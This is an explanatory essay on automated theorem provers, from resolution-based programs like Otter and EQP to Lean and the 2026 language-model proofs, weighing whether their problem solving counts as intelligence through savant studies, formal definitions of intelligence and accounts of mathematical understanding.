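# Automated theorem provers and whether solving problems without understanding is intelligence

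## What theorem provers do and why their intelligence is disputed

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches by itself for a proof of a mathematical statement from given assumptions. Such programs date from the 1950s. For decades they proved mostly small results, and most mathematicians ignored them. In 2026, AI systems based on large language models settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the spacing of the prime numbers.

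Hardly anyone doubts that automated theorem provers can produce correct proofs, but people disagree about whether to call this ability intelligence. Some say that solving problems that defeated mathematicians for generations is intelligence if anything is. Others say it is only a talent, because the prover does not know what its theorems mean or what they are for, and that the intelligence belongs to the researchers who build it and choose its problems. The answer depends largely on what the programs do, which differs from one program to another.

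### Formal proof

A proof in a mathematics journal is prose with formulas in it and leaves gaps for a trained reader to fill, but a formal proof has no gaps. A formal proof belongs to a logic. In *The Philosophy of Automated Theorem Proving*, the philosopher Pelletier defines a logic as a vocabulary with rules for which strings of symbols are well formed, together with a definition of which arrangements of those strings count as proofs.

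A formal statement is a well-formed string. An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without argument. A rule of inference permits a new statement to be derived from earlier statements of certain forms. For instance, from "p" and "if p then q", one may derive "q". A formal proof is a finite list of statements that ends with the theorem, where each statement is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements.

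Whether a list passes this test depends only on the shapes of its lines. According to Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, the mathematician David Hilbert made this point about geometry, holding that correct reasoning about points, lines and planes should stay correct if one puts tables, chairs and beer mugs in their place. Henri Poincaré disliked what this implied, and his complaint about proof without understanding is older than the computer. On this view, he wrote in 1908, to prove a theorem it is "not necessary or even useful to know what it means", and one might as well have the legendary machine in Chicago that took in live pigs and turned out sausages.

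### How a classical prover searches

A classical prover applies fixed logical rules and hand-written search heuristics, and it learns nothing from text. The user supplies assumptions and a conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Automated Reasoning*, 2001), and the rest can be automatic. With Prover9, a widely used program of this type, the user "simply gives it formulas representing the problem" (*Prover9 Manual*, 2007).

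The most popular method is refutation. The program adds the negation of the conclusion to the assumptions, derives consequences, and stops when it reaches a contradiction. A contradiction means that the assumptions and the negation cannot all be true together, so the conclusion must be true whenever the assumptions are.

The program derives most new statements by resolution, a rule that Alan Robinson published in its modern form in 1965. From "p or q" and "not-q or r", resolution yields "p or r", because p must be true if q is false, and r must be true if q is true. Before applying the rule, the program rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of simple statements or their negations joined by "or". Another procedure, unification, finds the substitutions that make two clauses match, so that a clause about every x can be resolved with a clause about one particular a. Resolving "p" with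 "not-p" leaves a clause with nothing in it, called the empty clause, which is the contradiction that ends the search.

Resolution is suitable for a machine because it is sound and refutation complete. Being sound, it never leads from truths to a falsehood. Refutation completeness means that if the clauses contradict one another, some chain of resolution steps will reach the empty clause.

Finding that chain is the hard part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a toy problem: if everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R, then something is R. A program that derives every available consequence, level by level, needs 21 lines and derives one of them six times, while a program that always works from its latest result needs eight. Research problems can take hundreds of thousands of steps, so developers spend much of their effort on pruning the search. One standard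 trick is to discard a clause when a more general one is already present. Another is to avoid combining the background assumptions with each other, since they are presumably consistent and any contradiction must involve the denied conclusion.

No amount of pruning can guarantee that a prover will reach an answer. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every set of axioms and every conjecture, whether a proof exists. A run may find a proof, establish that there is none, or run out of time or memory.

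### One theorem from start to finish

A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them, a and b, into an element ab. Bracketing makes no difference, so (ab)c = a(bc). There is an identity element e with ea = ae = a, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give e. Order may make a difference. For example, quarter turns of a die about two different axes leave it in different positions depending on which turn comes first.

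Suppose now that every element is its own inverse, so that xx = e for every x. Then ab = ba for all a and b. The short human proof starts with the expression a(abab)b. Its middle part is ab combined with itself, which is e, so the whole expression is aeb, or ab. Regrouped, the same expression is (aa)(ba)(bb), which is e(ba)e, or ba. Therefore ab = ba.

Lusk and McCune (1992), in *An Entry in the 1992 Overbeek Theorem-Proving Contest*, gave this theorem to Otter, a classical prover from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Otter received twenty clauses. In them P(x, y, z) stands for xy = z, though only for the human reader, since for the program's purposes P is a letter with three slots. The clauses that the proof went on to use were these:

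- P(e, x, x) and P(x, e, x), meaning ex = x and xe = x
- P(x, x, e), meaning xx = e
- two clauses that together express the rule about brackets
- P(a, b, c), meaning ab = c
- not P(b, a, c), meaning that ba is not c

The last two are the denial of the theorem. They posit a particular pair, a and b, whose product changes when the order does. From there Otter derived four facts, given here in ordinary notation with the reasons spelled out:

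1. cb = a, because cb = (ab)b = a(bb) = ae = a.
2. ac = b, because ac = a(ab) = (aa)b = eb = b.
3. ca = b, because by line 1 ca = c(cb) = (cc)b = eb = b.
4. ba = c, because by line 2 ba = (ac)a = a(ca), by line 3 that is ab, and ab is c.

Line 4 contradicts the clause stating that ba is not c, and the search stopped there, after 0.20 seconds. Otter returned the proof as a list of clauses, each with the numbers of the clauses it came from. The program had generated 222 clauses and kept 13, discarding nearly all the others because existing clauses covered them. It reached the theorem by a different route, and the expression a(abab)b appears nowhere in the output.

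Nothing in the twenty clauses bears on why anyone wants the result. The word "group" does not occur in them, and neither does any hint of whether the theorem is a textbook exercise or, as here, an entry in a contest. An oddity in the test literature makes the same point. *GRP axioms*, a listing of group theory problems from a standard library for testing provers, has this theorem in several encodings, and a few entries later comes a problem with the title "Unknown meaning". It involves a property q and two functions j and h, and the task is to prove that the identity element has the property q. Whoever gave it that title apparently did not know what q was, and the problem works perfectly well as a test regardless. (With some effort one can see that q behaves like the property of commuting with every element. The identity obviously has it.)

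### Proof assistants and language-model provers

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. A classical prover has to find a proof, but a proof assistant can start from one supplied by a person or another program. Lean is the proof assistant that matters most for the events of 2026. Leonardo de Moura created it, and it first appeared in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Mathematicians tend to use Lean for Mathlib, its large shared library of formally checked mathematics, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives as the main reason for choosing it.

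De Moura's slides, *Lean*, illustrate proof checking with a proof that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so the proof must supply a k. Lean accepts k = 1, which gives 3, and rejects k = 2, which gives 5. The part of Lean that makes this decision is a small program called the kernel, which checks a proof of any length by testing whether each step fits one of the permitted rules. This test involves only symbols, so it requires no knowledge of number theory or whatever else the symbols describe. Nor does it matter where the proof came from. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, describes the arrangement as "untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base".

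The kernel can have bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents turned out in 2026 to be very good at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels so that users can check a proof several times. One of these has a formal proof of consistency relative to ordinary set theory. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote both that kernel and the consistency proof, under close supervision from the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

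A subtler weakness is that a kernel certifies the formal statement it receives, which may not be the intended one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses this problem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which concerns 722 papers of AI mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. Around 45% of them came with Lean code. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard notes that for around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but someone had to compare the two statements to find the difference.

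A language-model prover is an AI system based on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose or in a formal language such as Lean. People have to check the prose proofs, and they do find errors; a sign mistake has since invalidated three of OpenAI's papers that had no Lean code. When the system writes in Lean, it can test its own attempts. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe how the model translates the problem into formal language, proposes steps and predicts which paths look promising, while Lean verifies the steps. If Lean rejects a step, the model can try another.

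A language model differs greatly from Otter. No list of inference rules limits what it writes, and it can write nonsense as fluently as mathematics, which is why the checker is so useful. Its training text also contains a great deal of human writing about mathematics, including explanations of why particular theorems matter, whereas Otter had twenty clauses.

### From the Logic Theorist to the Riemann hypothesis

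The idea of reasoning by calculation goes back at least to Leibniz in the seventeenth century. In 1870 William Stanley Jevons presented the Royal Society with his Logical Piano, which Beeson calls the first machine to do mechanical inference. Theorem-proving programs appeared soon after computers. By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise deriving mathematics from logic. They tried to credit the program as a co-author. Two years later Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.

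The prediction took closer to forty years to come true. In 1976 a computer helped to prove the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map on a plane, but its role was to check 1,476 cases to which mathematicians had reduced the problem. Beeson counts the prediction as fulfilled in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem. This asks whether three short equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians of the century, had worked on it without success. People had already shown that deriving one further equation would be enough, and EQP derived it in a run of eight days. The proof was fifteen lines long, and nobody noticed it for a day. The *New York Times* wrote that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Beeson invites readers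 to try the problem themselves and tells them that they need not understand the equations, since they may not use anything about the symbols beyond what the equations contain.

Few mathematicians changed their habits as a result. In 2020, Buzzard said in Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* that computers "have never solved a hard problem on their own", which was a fair description of the field. The same article described an early experiment at Google in which a language model produced thousands of conjectures, about 13% of which were both provable and new. By 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that worked in Lean, had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, according to The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*.

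In 2024 it was still respectable to doubt that AI could solve research problems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) classed the AI methods that had settled open questions so far, including the Robbins problem, as brute-force search. They argued that open questions would stay hard for machines for the same reason they are hard for people. Their argument rests on theorems about the class of all mathematical statements, and those theorems still hold. But their examples of substantial open questions included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and both had been solved by the end of 2026.

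OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and its 722 papers the month after. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found working with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement, and several kernels then accepted the proof.

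The release did not include a version that a person could read. Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". For the moment, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but could not explain why. This was a rather pure case of the proof without understanding that Poincaré feared in 1908.

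### The argument

The case against calling provers intelligent has no single known author in its complete form. People tend to state one part of it and take the rest for granted. Three of its words need fixing first. Talent is high performance in a limited range of tasks, whatever the ability outside that range. Understanding is a grasp of what a statement means, why it holds and how it connects with other things, and philosophers differ on what such a grasp consists of. Intelligence is the word in dispute. As a working sense it can mean the ability to deal well with a wide range of problems, including new ones, but the argument starts from a stricter demand:

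1. Intelligence requires understanding what one is doing and what it is for.
2. Theorem provers lack this understanding.
3. So theorem provers have talent only, and not intelligence.
4. Whatever is useful serves goals.
5. The goals that a prover's results serve are the researchers' goals.
6. So the intelligence is the researchers' too.

The first three lines are about the machine. Given that provers do perform well, line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it must also reject one of them. Cases like Otter's run make line 2 look obvious. It may look less obvious for a system that has learned from most of the mathematics ever written.

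The last three lines are about the people. A theorem may be useful in a later proof or to an engineer, and on this argument it always serves somebody's purpose. A prover has at most a borrowed goal, one it serves only because somebody else has it or assigned it. For example, Ross Overbeek proposed a contest in 1990 to stimulate work on theorem-proving programs, and Ewing Lusk and William McCune later entered Otter in it. Otter only ran until it found a contradiction. "Researchers" in lines 5 and 6 covers both the builders, who design and train a system, and the directors, who choose its problems, steer its work and interpret the results. The builders and directors may be the same people, as they largely were at Argonne, or they may not know each other.

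Line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5 only with a further assumption, usually unstated, that the intelligence in a piece of work belongs to whoever has the goals the work serves. Someone might therefore agree that a prover has no intelligence and still deny that the intelligence must belong to somebody else.

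## Talent and intelligence

A chess grandmaster's talent does not count against the grandmaster's intelligence, so the claim that theorem provers have *only* talent must mean that they lack something else. In the working sense of intelligence, a system with only talent would handle few kinds of problem, or would fail on problems unlike those its makers prepared it for. Critics of provers also require understanding, which is harder to check than range or performance on unfamiliar problems.

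In psychology, the word "talent" often suggests an inborn gift. Pring's *Savant Talent* calls the notion elusive and describes a dispute over whether practice can fully explain talent. The origin doesn't matter for provers, whose talent can be narrow whether it comes from their code or their training.

### Savants

To find out whether a talent can exist without general intelligence, psychologists studied savants, people with a cognitive or developmental disability who also have an exceptional skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that many autistic people object to the term, partly because it feeds a stereotype about autism. According to Heavey's (1997) doctoral thesis, Darold Treffert distinguished savants whose skill stands out only beside their other abilities from those whose skill would be outstanding in anybody. He put the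 documented cases of the rarer, outstanding kind at fewer than 100.

The study closest to theorem proving is about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. In *Factors and primes*, Hermelin and O'Connor (1990) worked with a young autistic man, called M.A. or Michael in the literature, who could break large numbers into their factors. He had no speech and no measurable vocabulary. The blog post *Verbatim* (2006) quotes the study on how his ability with primes was discovered. Nobody had asked him about primes before, so a list of numbers for him to factorise included a few. His mother reported that "he looked at me as if I were mad" when he reached them.

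Hermelin and O'Connor compared M.A. with a control subject who had a degree in mathematics. Both had to factorise three-, four- and five-digit numbers, pick out the primes from lists of numbers of the same sizes, and produce primes between given limits. The two made a similar number of errors, often on the same numbers, but M.A. was much faster. Figures in Loconsole and Regolin's *Are prime numbers special?* (2022) suggest a larger difference in accuracy. Above 10,000, M.A. was right 70% of the time and the control 40%, and below 10,000 M.A. reached 85%. This is hard to reconcile with a similar number of errors, unless the figures come from only one of the tasks.

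The errors suggest that the two of them rejected numbers divisible by 3 or 11 and accepted many of the rest. This method is quick but misses some composite numbers. For example, 10,001 has no small prime factors, but it is not prime because it is 73 times 137.

In *A specific calculating ability* (1998), Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin then asked whether M.A. was calculating or had simply memorised the primes. If he had memorised them, he should recognise them easily, whereas if he was calculating, primes should take him longest because no trial division rules them out. For example, 903 can be ruled out as soon as one tries 3, but confirming 907 means trying every prime up to 29. M.A.'s response times fitted calculation, as did those of mathematics students. M.A. also did far better than his IQ would predict on a test of how quickly a person takes in information.

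Yamaguchi (2009), in *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, finds savants' ability to recognize primes less mysterious than it sounds. The 1990 results fit someone who divides only by 2, 3 and 5, and since the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, only 3 requires actual division. The largest number in the 1998 experiments was 993, which needs at most nine more divisions after 2 and 5 are ruled out. Yamaguchi is more skeptical of the most famous case, the autistic twins who, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks in 1985, exchanged enormous primes for fun but couldn't do simple arithmetic. Sacks described checking their numbers against a book of primes of up to ten digits, but no book could hold that many. When asked about it, Sacks no longer had the book and thought it might have stopped at eight digits.

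It is also unclear how low M.A.'s intelligence is, since a man without language will do badly on many intelligence tests however well he reasons. Welling (1994) points out in *Prime Number Identification in Idiots Savants* that M.A. scored highly on the Progressive Matrices, a nonverbal test of completing abstract patterns. This seems to be common among autistic people. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence* found that 38 autistic children scored on average 30 percentile points higher on that test than on the Wechsler scales, which rely more on language.

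Calendar savants, who can name the weekday of a distant date, are more numerous, so researchers can compare them with one another. The calendar suits them because it is full of regularities. The first of March and the first of November always fall on the same weekday, and the whole pattern repeats every 28 years unless a century year without a leap day interrupts it. Pring describes one savant who took 1.9 seconds to name the weekday of 15 December 1964 and another who took 50.8 seconds for 7 January 613. O'Connor (2000), in *Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, reports on ten calendar savants with IQs from 50 to 97. Those with higher IQs were more accurate and knew more of the regularities, from which O'Connor infers that "the talent depends on intelligence". A correlation among ten people is weak evidence for that claim, though an earlier study of eight calendar savants had found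 something similar. Heavey cites work that found the reverse among savant artists. Judges who did not know who had made each drawing gave the best marks to the artists with the lowest non-verbal IQs.

Such talents can be narrow. Yamaguchi describes a boy who was good with calendars but, when asked for 1981 minus 1963, guessed 9,000 and then 3. When asked how old someone born in 1963 would be in 1981, he usually got it right, and he could even work out 2302 minus 1841 in that form. He could do the subtraction only when the question was about dates.

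In *Numbers and Letters*, Pring and Hermelin (2002) found much more flexibility in a calendar savant called Peter. They asked a mathematics professor, a university secretary and Peter to match letters with numbers under rules that Peter had apparently never practised. In one task, the letters of five consecutive alphabets were numbered from 1 upwards, so that 67 stood for O. In another, the alphabet ran backwards. The hardest task used three consecutive alphabets, with the first and last reversed. Peter made no errors. The professor was faster on the new rules, and the secretary gave many wrong answers and did not attempt the hardest task. Peter's overall IQ was 90, and he could not understand arithmetic problems presented as everyday stories.

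Savants show that brilliance in one area is poor evidence of ability in others. Anyone who had seen only M.A.'s factorisations would have expected him at least to be able to talk about them, but he could not. Savants are much weaker evidence that talent can exist without any intelligence. M.A. was following a procedure, and Peter learned new rules at once when they were close to what he was good at. If provers are like savants, they probably have some intelligence within their range, so the comparison gives the "talent only" view less support than its believers would want.

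### Three technical definitions

Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to define the difference between talent and intelligence precisely enough to measure it. The AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes having a skill from acquiring one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks.

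Suppose that two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at a new board game, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. They are equally skilled, but the program that needed fifty games is far more intelligent by this definition. Chollet writes that "skill is merely the output of the process of intelligence". Developers can therefore give a program skill without intelligence, either by writing a winning strategy into it or by supplying so much practice that hardly any position is new to it. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a system can excel at any number of tasks and still generalise to almost no others.

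In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker agrees that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word. That seems right, since an elderly physicist who is slow to learn new software may still be the most intelligent person in the department.

Gignac and Szodorai emphasise novelty in their 2024 paper, *Defining intelligence*. According to Walker (2026), in *ChatGPT on Intelligence*, a summary written by ChatGPT, they define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. "Maximal" means that a system is judged by its best performance, so ordinary lapses don't count against it. They distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is performance in a domain where the system has had instruction or practice, and from expertise, which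 is a high level of specialised proficiency after extensive training. They concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown artificial achievement and expertise but not yet intelligence.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made range the central thing in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had gone through some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and distilled them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that an agent can act on and that returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze, and rewards stand in for goals. The formula, as *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) gives it, is in plain notation:

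Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

A toy case with only three environments, of complexity 1, 2 and 3, shows what the formula does with specialists:

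| Agent | Value in A (weight 1/2) | Value in B (weight 1/4) | Value in C (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generalist, which is mediocre at every task, scores three and a half times as high as the specialist in C, which is perfect at the most complex task and useless at the others. This matches the intuition that talent is not intelligence. But the specialist in A is just as narrow and outscores the generalist, only because its one task is the simplest.

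The full measure has the same weakness. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few below that. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. In a language where C had the shortest program and A the longest, their weights would be swapped, and the specialist in C would score 0.5 and overtake the generalist. More generally, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that for any environment, one can choose a language in which that environment determines the score almost entirely. Nor can anyone compute a real system's score, since no program can calculate K for every environment. The formula states precisely the idea that range matters, but it does not provide a neutral way to combine results from different environments.

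### A prover with one talent

EQP, which settled the Robbins problem in 1996, only derived equations from other equations. It could not play noughts and crosses or explain what a Boolean algebra is.

EQP had almost no intelligence by Chollet's definition, because it acquired no skills. William McCune had built in everything it could do, and working on the Robbins problem for eight days did not make it any better at solving the next one. Its score on Legg and Hutter's measure would be close to zero, because it could not act in most environments.

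EQP seems to meet Gignac and Szodorai's definition, read literally, because it used a computational algorithm to achieve a very novel goal, solving the Robbins problem. A natural reply is that the Robbins problem was a new instance of a familiar kind of problem, since McCune had built EQP to derive equations from other equations. On this reading, EQP had expertise, and a test of intelligence needs tasks of a new kind.

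Even so, whether EQP has "a limited range" depends on how one counts problems. EQP could attempt any problem about equations, and there are infinitely many. It looks narrow because people have chosen, reasonably, to group all of these under one heading while giving chess, cookery and conversation a heading each.

### Provers that do other things

The phrase "mere talent" does not fit the language models behind the results of 2026, because no plausible way of grouping tasks makes everything they do a single talent. People use Claude, the model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to write programs and to talk about nearly anything. Its kernel for Lean was software engineering, and the accompanying consistency proof was logic.

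It used to be hard to tell whether such models can deal with new problems, because the answer to a test question may be in the training text. Open problems remove this difficulty, since the training text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis or solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Lean also makes the marking about as objective as it can be, provided that the formal statement matches the problem. Open problems are not a standardised test, since the public hears more about successes than about failed attempts. But if intelligence is *maximal* capacity to achieve novel goals, it should be judged by the successes.

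When a model trained on a vast amount of mathematics proves something new, it is partly doing a familiar kind of task, so a sceptic could say, as with EQP, that it shows only expertise. But the same was true of every mathematician who tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody would have called a human proof of it mere expertise. The objection is also much weaker when the same system can write software and discuss a novel, because "expertise" was the right word for EQP only because McCune had prepared it for one kind of problem.

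The sceptic has a stronger argument under Chollet's definition. No mathematician has read more than a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. If two systems reach the same skill and one needed thousands of times as much text, it has used its experience less efficiently and is to that extent less intelligent. Counting only what the model reads after training, when it may pick up a new notation from a page of examples, does not change this. The training text then counts as part of the model's priors instead of its experience, and Chollet's definition accounts for both.

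But people have priors too, from evolution, and there is no agreed way to weigh those against a library. The definition also gives credit for generalising to difficult new tasks, and a problem open since 1859 was presumably difficult. Language models are quite possibly less efficient learners than people. That would make them less intelligent than their theorems suggest, but it would not mean that they have no intelligence.

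### A collection of talents

The argument so far has assumed that intelligence is something more than a collection of talents, but it may be only that. The psychologist Michael Howe took this view of people. According to Heavey, he held that human abilities are separate from one another, that no general factor controls them, and that savants are only extreme cases of an independence found in everyone. On this view, test scores tend to rise and fall together because the tests share elements or draw on the same personal traits. Howard Gardner, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, similarly argued that people have no all-purpose mechanism and are ready for certain intellectual operations but unable to manage others.

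If Howe is right, it is confused to say that a system with enough talents has no intelligence, much like saying that a place with enough houses and streets is not a town. EQP and a mathematician would differ only in how many talents each has, and a language model would fall somewhere between them.

The main evidence on the other side is that abilities correlate. Calendar savants with higher IQs are better with calendars, although working with a calendar is nothing like taking a vocabulary test. Mike Anderson tried to account for both facts by proposing a basic processing mechanism, which varies in speed from person to person and limits most thinking, and more specialised mechanisms, one of which brain damage might spare. In this theory, a savant has a slow general mechanism and one exceptionally good specialised one. M.A.'s result on the speed test is hard to reconcile with this, because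 his general speed was apparently not slow.

Heavey reports Howe's suggestion that ordinary people have less uneven abilities than savants because they are better at transferring existing skills to new circumstances. This concession matters for machines. The ability to transfer skills is more than another talent in the collection because it turns some talents into others, and it is close to what Chollet wants to measure. Without it, a skill can stay as narrow as that of the boy who could subtract only dates.

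Gignac and Szodorai propose looking for a general factor in AI systems as psychologists do in people, by giving many systems a wide range of tasks under standard conditions and checking whether those that do well on some tasks also do well on others. The results would perhaps be less informative than they are for people, because if a developer trains its newest system on more data of every kind, the scores will rise together whether or not the abilities have anything in common inside the system.

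### Strange intelligence

Language models also fail at things that people find easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common criticism that such failures show the models' successes were never intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they argue that it has so many dimensions that any single scale combining them would be arbitrary. They contrast the "familiar" intelligence of humans with the "strange intelligence" of AI, which can be superhuman at one task and subhuman at another, sometimes within the same subject.

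Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example comes from image recognition. Researchers can make a program label an image as something absurd by changing it in ways that no person would notice. Critics concluded that the program had never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point instead to experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such programs respond consistently to features of images that people cannot see. The programs did have a method of recognizing objects, but it differed from the one people use, and this caused the mistakes. Optical illusions likewise fool nearly everyone, and nobody thinks this shows that people lack general intelligence.

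A defender of this view could explain away any failure as strangeness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by limiting their claim. They hold that a bizarre failure does not count against general intelligence if it occurs on its own or on a small range of tasks, but that failure across a wide range would. They apply the same rule to success, so an excellent result on one type of task is not evidence of broad ability. Their example is the IQ test. Language models could already beat the human average on such tests by 2024, but the link between those puzzles and other abilities is known only in people. By this rule, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, taken alone, would show no more about Claude's general intelligence than the Robbins problem showed about EQP's, and evidence of generality would have to come from the other things Claude can do.

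Some agents can still be compared without a single scale. In the toy case, the ranking of the generalist and the specialists depended on the weights, but an agent that scored 0.5 in A and B and 1 in C would beat the specialist in C under any weights. A language model that can write and run a program like EQP outranks EQP in roughly this way, because it can do what EQP did and much more. A language model and a human mathematician can't be ranked this way, because each can do things that the other cannot.

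None of this addresses the first line of the argument, which makes understanding the requirement rather than range. A system might succeed in many environments without understanding what it was doing in any of them. Anyone who still claims that a general model has only talent has to rely on that possibility, because the model's range is no longer narrow enough to support the claim.

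## Whether solving a problem requires understanding it

A student can pass an algebra test by applying memorised rules, and the teacher may still say the student doesn't understand algebra. Critics of provers judge every machine proof the same way. Whether this is fair depends on what understanding is, and people use the word for at least four things: knowing what the symbols refer to, following a proof step by step, seeing why the theorem holds, and having the experience of insight. A mathematician often has all four at once, so they are easy to mistake for one thing.

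### Four things called understanding

Fearnley-Sander (1996), in *Automated Theorem Proving and Its Prospects*, uses the sentence "for every x there is a y such that x * y = 1" to show what reference adds. If the star stands for addition of real numbers, the sentence is true, because y can be 1 − x. If it stands for multiplication, the sentence is false, because no number times 0 gives 1. Someone who doesn't know what the star refers to can't tell whether the sentence is true, but can still derive consequences that hold under any reading that makes it true.

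Pure mathematicians often see an advantage in proofs that don't depend on what the symbols refer to. Otter's theorem about groups holds for any collection of things that obeys the axioms, so its symbols don't refer to particular things, and a human can prove it without having any in mind. Not knowing what the symbols refer to is a more serious problem in arithmetic. "Prime" has a definite meaning there, and a system that proves theorems about primes but can't tell that 7 is one is missing something.

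Following a proof, in the thinnest sense, means checking that each step obeys the rules, and Lean's kernel does this more reliably than any person. Poincaré observed in 1908 that most readers also want to know why the steps are "linked together in one order rather than in another". Building on this remark in *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris hold that people understand a proof when they can rationally reconstruct the plan behind it. A written proof is like a newspaper report that lists what bank robbers did, and the plan is what led them to do those things in that order.

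One of Hamami and Morris's examples is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, it is 2k for some whole number k, and n² + 3n equals 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, it is 2k + 1, and n² + 3n equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both results are even, so the theorem holds. The plan is a tree of intentions. The intention to prove the theorem splits into proving it for even n, proving it for odd n and combining the two. The first two split again into smaller steps. According to Hamami and Morris, a reader who understands the proof can recover this tree and reproduce the reasoning behind it, such as why someone with this goal would think of separating even from odd. They don't restrict such reasoning to people, and they note that it resembles the "tactics" in some theorem-proving software, especially a prover that Ganesalingam and Gowers designed to imitate human mathematicians.

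A reader can grasp the plan of proving that n² + 3n is even by checking even and odd n separately, and still not see why the theorem is true. The reader learns only that the calculation gives an even number in both cases. Factoring the expression as n(n + 3) explains the result, because n and n + 3 differ by an odd number, so one of them must be even. It also makes it obvious that any other odd number could replace the 3.

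*Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) gives a deeper pair of proofs. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². The same is true of the product of any two such numbers. One proof uses school algebra to show that (a² + b²)(c² + d²) equals (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anyone can check this by multiplying out both sides, but the result still looks like a coincidence.

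The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by its conjugate, a − bi, gives a² + b², which is called its norm. So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of these numbers. In arithmetic, i and −i are interchangeable, so swapping them throughout a correct calculation leaves it correct. The norm of a product is therefore the product of the norms. If x and y are norms, then xy is also a norm, and so a sum of two squares.

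Avigad thinks we should make sense of such differences by treating understanding as a set of abilities. A teacher who says that a student understands groups means that the student can recognise examples, tell different types apart, apply the theorems and so on. The proof with norms conveys more understanding because a reader who has absorbed it can do more, including with other number systems. Avigad argues that a theory of mathematical understanding can describe these abilities without settling how a brain, an algorithm or a neural network implements them.

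He also says that the proof with norms typically brings on an "aha moment". Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024) make this experience central in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?*. For them, understanding in the strong sense involves a conscious subject immediately grasping meaning, as in the "eureka" of someone who finally sees a mathematical idea. But even in people, this experience is a poor test of the abilities involved in understanding. Mathematicians have had moments of insight about arguments that turned out to contain a mistake, and a tired lecturer can explain a proof well while feeling nothing in particular.

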